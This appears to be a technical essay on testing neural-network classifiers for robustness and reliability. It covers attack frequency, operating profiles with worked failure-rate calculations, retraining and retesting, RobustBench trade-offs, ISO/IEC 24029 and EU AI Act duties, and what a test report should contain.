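The number of failures caused by attacks also depends on how often people attack and what methods they use. In the 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers usually get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Their examples include websites that imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. Attackers can try to get such a page past an image-based detector by altering the company's logo, without calculating anything about the network.

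Robust accuracy does not predict a deployed network's error rate, which also depends on how often the network is attacked. Suppose that a network has a clean error rate of 5%, that one in 10,000 of its inputs comes from an attacker, and that half of those attacks succeed. The attacks then cause errors on 0.005% of all inputs, and ordinary mistakes are about 1,000 times as common. The attacks may still do more harm, because an attacker can choose the input and when to submit it. Tests of a product that people have reason to attack should include simple evasions as well as PGD, because a network that resists PGD at 8/255 may still accept a cropped or redrawn logo.

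### From image classifiers to language models

The main obstacle to applying these image classifier results to language models is the difference in their security problems, rather than language models' much larger size. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that security problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the earlier problems with classifiers.

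A robustness test on CIFAR-10 has ten possible answers, a correct label for each image and a limit, ε, on how much an attack can change the image, so a program can instantly check whether the attack has succeeded. A general-purpose language model has no single task to secure. Users may type anything, so ε has no natural equivalent, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. There may also be many acceptable answers and no agreed line between harmful and harmless ones.

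Testers often use another program to judge the answers, which adds its own errors. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the program flags all ten along with 5% of the harmless ones. It then reports about 60 harmful answers. With an image classifier, the tester only has to compare the predicted class with the label.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has no direct counterpart for a language model, and a defence that works within an L∞ limit may have no equivalent limit to rely on when the input is a written request. As with image classifiers, attacks can disprove a language model's robustness but cannot prove it. One harmful answer, confirmed by people, refutes the claim that the model never gives one, but if a search finds none, a stronger attack might still succeed.

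## From test results to a decision on deployment

Deciding whether a classifier is ready for use requires an estimate of how often it will fail. A list of confirmed failures doesn't provide this, because some failing inputs turn up every hour and others almost never. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Attacks and test input generators are used for debug testing. Zhao cites an old study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

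### Weighting failures by an operating profile

An operating profile is an estimate of how often each kind of input will occur in use. The tester sorts inputs into groups, measures the failure rate $p_i$ in each group and weights it by the group's share of use, $w_i$:

$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

| Kind of image | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
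| Clear | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Blurred | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Dark | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| All | 100% | | 0.82% |

Nearly half of the errors come from dark images, although only one image in 50 is dark. A plain average of the three failure rates would be 7.7%, more than nine times the correct figure. The usual score on CIFAR-10-C has the same weakness, since it gives every corruption and severity equal weight and includes no clear images.

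The test set can have different proportions from the profile. If 10,000 images followed the profile's proportions, only 200 would be dark, and the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from 0.65% to 0.99%. With 6,500 clear, 2,200 blurred and 1,300 dark images, the interval would be narrower, from 0.70% to 0.94%. Zhao describes the general approach of testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then correcting for this with the weights.

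In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same sum to much smaller groups. They divide the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should share one correct label. They then estimate the failure share in each cell and multiply it by the chance that an input falls there. Their simplest example has two numbers per input and 62,500 cells. The average failure share was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by that chance, because inputs were most common near the class boundary, where the network also failed most.

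Images would need far too many cells, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder and tested only the most common cells.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered test images | 2.35% | 8.53% |
| Average failure share without weights | 10.66% | 23.81% |
| Average failure share with weights | 3.65% | 23.44% |

Weighting cut the MNIST figure by two-thirds and hardly changed the CIFAR-10 figure. Neither weighted figure can be used to forecast a product's failure rate, because the profile came from the datasets. When a cell contained no labelled image, Zhao and colleagues treated the network's most common answer there as correct. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the cell would therefore count as almost free of failures.

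Their confidence bounds also look too narrow. For the two-number example, they report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.49%, almost the same as the estimate. Their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88% for that variance. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, or the calculation left out a square root. They give no bounds for the image datasets.

### Where the profile comes from and what happens if it is wrong

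A profile requires a record of which kinds of image arrive, but not their correct labels, so it is usually easier to collect than test data. Zhao and colleagues suggest using records from earlier applications, simulations and expert estimates. A camera running at the intended site for a few weeks before release can also provide these records. Each group should contain images of similar difficulty, because mixing slightly dim images with nearly black ones hides the difference between them.

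Short records leave a lot of uncertainty. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns systems built from several language models, uses a method that gives a range for each share. If $m$ of $M$ recorded inputs belong to a group, the expected share lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the record. With $s = 2$ and one dark image in 50, the range is 1.9% to 5.8%. With 100 dark images in 5,000, it is 2.00% to 2.04%. This range shows only how much the starting assumptions matter. Sampling error is a separate problem, and for one dark image in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%.

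An error in the share of a fragile group has a large effect on the overall failure rate. If 6% of images are dark instead of 2%, and the share of clear images falls to 86%, the rate rises from 0.82% to 1.61%. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives an example in which the wrong mix of test data reverses a verdict. A network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the customer requires 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about 3 dogs for every 4 cats, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by reweighting their results to this ratio.

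Wiesbrock builds profiles for complicated settings, such as railway lines, from the frequency of each condition and a description of how the conditions depend on one another. Ignoring this dependence can give the wrong frequency for combinations of conditions. When 30% of images are taken at night and 10% in rain, 3% would show both if the conditions were independent. If 60% of the rain images are taken at night, the true share is 6%.

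One profile may also not suit every customer. If half of a customer's images are dark and 8% are blurred, the same network fails 10.3% of the time. A team can publish the failure rate for each group so that customers can apply their own weights. No profile covers an attacker, who chooses inputs because the network fails on them, so the report should give results under attack separately.

### The options after a failed test

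Suppose the team required a failure rate of 0.5% or less. The next table compares four options for 100,000 images. The effects of retraining and the confidence rule are invented for the example.

| Option | Errors by the network | Images sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 820 | 0 |
| Retrain, cutting failures on dark images to 8% but raising those on clear images to 0.35% | 715 | 0 |
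| Refuse all dark images | 420 | 2,000 |
| Refuse the least confident 5%, which include 60% of the errors | 328 | 5,000 |

Retraining prevents 240 errors on dark images but causes 135 new ones on clear images, a net reduction of 105. Clear images are 45 times as common, so even a small rise in their failure rate offsets much of the gain on dark images. If the failure rate on clear images rose to 0.47%, retraining would not reduce total errors.

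Refusing dark images is a restriction on use, and it works only if the product can recognise them reliably. Darkness is simple to check by measuring average brightness, but there may be no such check for an unfamiliar typeface or a new kind of vehicle. A restriction stated only in the manual will prevent fewer errors than one the software enforces.

A confidence rule can catch errors whose causes nobody identified, but it would miss the confident errors typical of attacks. An attacker who knows the rule can also search for images that pass it, so the team has to attack the network and the rule together. The team also has to check that people have time to label the extra images the rule sends them, and that they label them correctly.

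Withholding release is right if no option meets the pass mark, and may be right if the overall failure rate is acceptable but one group's rate is not. A failure rate of 20% on dark images adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, but it could be intolerable if those images show pedestrians at night.

### Retraining and testing on fresh failures

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, combine testing and retraining in a loop:

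1. Generate altered images that the current network gets wrong.
2. Add the most useful ones to the training data and retrain the network.
3. Measure accuracy on a separate set of adversarial examples and on unaltered images.
4. Stop if robustness meets the requirement and clean accuracy has not fallen too far. Otherwise repeat until the budget runs out.

FOSC, which measures whether a search such as PGD has finished, can help choose useful images. One strategy takes equal numbers of images from the top and bottom of the FOSC ranking, which mixes weak and strong adversarial examples.

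The number of failures found was a poor guide to how much retraining on them improved robustness. In 20 minutes, a generator guided by neuron coverage produced an average of 17,864 test images per dataset, and retraining on them improved robustness by 34.2%. RobOT's generator produced 13,667, but retraining on those improved robustness by 51.1%.

Retraining lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. These drops are small partly because the attacks were mild. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of PGD could change a pixel by at most 0.017, about half the usual limit. RobOT also adds a fixed batch of images in each round, whereas adversarial training generates new examples against the network at every step.

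The repaired networks did much worse on failures found by other tools. CIFAR-10 networks retrained on attack images correctly classified at most 25.3% of DeepXplore's images and 18.3% of DLFuzz's. Some of those images may no longer show their original class, as often happened with both tools on SVHN. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a repair for one kind of failure works for another.

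A retest on the original failures is even weaker evidence. If a developer retrains on 430 failures, the network may memorize those images and classify all 430 correctly, yet a new search could still find 400 others around the same seeds. The experiments with RobOT may have a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under an attack on the current network, but they describe only one validation set per dataset. If they generated it from the original network, it contains no examples generated to attack the repaired networks.

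For a sound retest, the tester divides the seed images into a repair set and a retest set before the repair begins. All versions of one seed stay in the same set, as do all photographs of the same physical sign. The developer trains only on confirmed failures from the repair set, since using an altered image whose label no longer fits would train the network to give a wrong answer. The tester then attacks the repaired network on the retest seeds, using at least one method not used in the repair, and repeats the ordinary tests to look for new errors. If the result leads to another repair, the next round needs new retest seeds because the old ones have influenced the network.

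### The cost of adversarial training

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with published figures for ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. The last two columns show the average difference in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | All matches | Exact matches only |
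|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

For the first group, Bunzel found a match for 96 of the 98 networks, but only 41 matches were exact. The gaps ranged from 0.11 to 15.76 points. One of the paper's figure captions gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy in this group, which is wrong according to both the paper's results and the leaderboard.

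The networks also differ in training data and other settings, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The choice of baseline affects the result too. Bunzel uses an accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common design, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%.

RobustBench ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an accuracy of 73.71% under attack. The second-ranked network is the same one with one operation added. It has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a stronger attack that used BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The added operation therefore seemed to gain 1.6 points under AutoAttack but lost 0.6 under the stronger attack. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no entries from after 2024, and Bunzel found none in July. Better networks may exist, since RobustBench lists only those that developers submit.

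The leading network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the leaderboard. A large loss of clean accuracy is therefore avoidable on CIFAR-10, but avoiding it takes a lot of computation. The network is much larger than a WideResNet-28-10, and its training used an additional 300 million synthetic images.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attacks within the limit always fool an ordinary network, and let $a$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers. With Bunzel's averages, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors if

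$$53.44\,a > 7.59\,(1-a)$$

which holds when $a$ is above 12.4%. For the leading network, compared with the ordinary one on the leaderboard, the threshold is about 1.5%. Few products face that many attacks. However, if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the first threshold falls to 0.14%. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as the better results of adversarially trained networks under strong random noise.

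### What ISO/IEC 24029 and the EU AI Act ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. CEN-CENELEC adopted it in Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023). Part 2 (ISO, 2023) is a full standard on choosing, applying and managing formal methods, which include the verifiers used to prove robustness. One of its criteria is stability, which roughly means that the output stays the same throughout a stated set of inputs.

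Part 3 will cover statistical methods, which suit failure shares and operating profiles better, but it is still a draft. ISO lists it as under development, with voting closed, and the text dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025) carries a notice that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. The series covers assessment methods, and the stated scopes of its three parts include no required score on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or any other dataset.

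Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures must address where appropriate.

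These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some kinds of biometric identification and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates.

Neither the series nor the Act treats a benchmark score as sufficient evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so benchmark results could form part of the evidence. But the article sets no numerical pass mark, and what is "appropriate" depends on the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis written partly to inform the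 standards, guidelines and benchmarks that would fill this gap.

A provider could reasonably use a CIFAR-10 result to show that its test program works, or to explain why it chose one training method over another. To show that a medical or industrial product is robust enough, it needs results on that product's own inputs, particularly because robustness to synthetic changes often does not carry over to natural ones. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist covers whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and has recorded tests under difficult conditions, but it gives no threshold either.

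### What to put in the test report

A usable report gives another tester enough detail to repeat the work and the person deciding on release a clear statement of what the result covers. The example entries below describe the earlier network tested on clear, blurred and dark images, this time with a pass mark of 1%.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Exact weights, image preparation steps and any rule for refusing images |
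| Claim | At most 1% of images misclassified at the named site, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval; fixed before the test |
| Operating profile | 90% clear, 8% blurred, 2% dark, from 50,000 images recorded at the site, with dates |
| Test images | 6,500 clear, 2,200 blurred and 1,300 dark, with the method of selection |
| Changes tested | Type and strength of each change; for small perturbations, the distance and ε in grey levels |
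| Searches | Attack settings, restarts and random seeds; verifier version, time limit and number of queries without an answer |
| Failures | 352 reported, of which people confirmed 339; the rule for disagreements |
| Result in ordinary use | 0.82%, with an interval of 0.70% to 0.94%, and the rate for each group |
| Result under attack | Robust accuracy at each ε, marked as an upper bound or as proven |
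| Repairs | What the developer changed, and results on seeds that played no part in the repair |
| Not tested | Snow, other cameras, stickers on objects |
| Conditions for a new test | Any change to the weights, camera or preparation steps, or a share of dark images above 2.3% |

If dark images replace clear ones, the upper end of the interval reaches the 1% pass mark when about 2.3% of images are dark. If 100 of 5,000 recorded images were dark, the true share could be as high as 2.4%, so the network might already miss the pass mark on the day of release. With 50,000 recorded images and the same share of dark ones, the upper limit is about 2.1%. After release, a program can count dark images without their correct labels, so the team can monitor their share every day.
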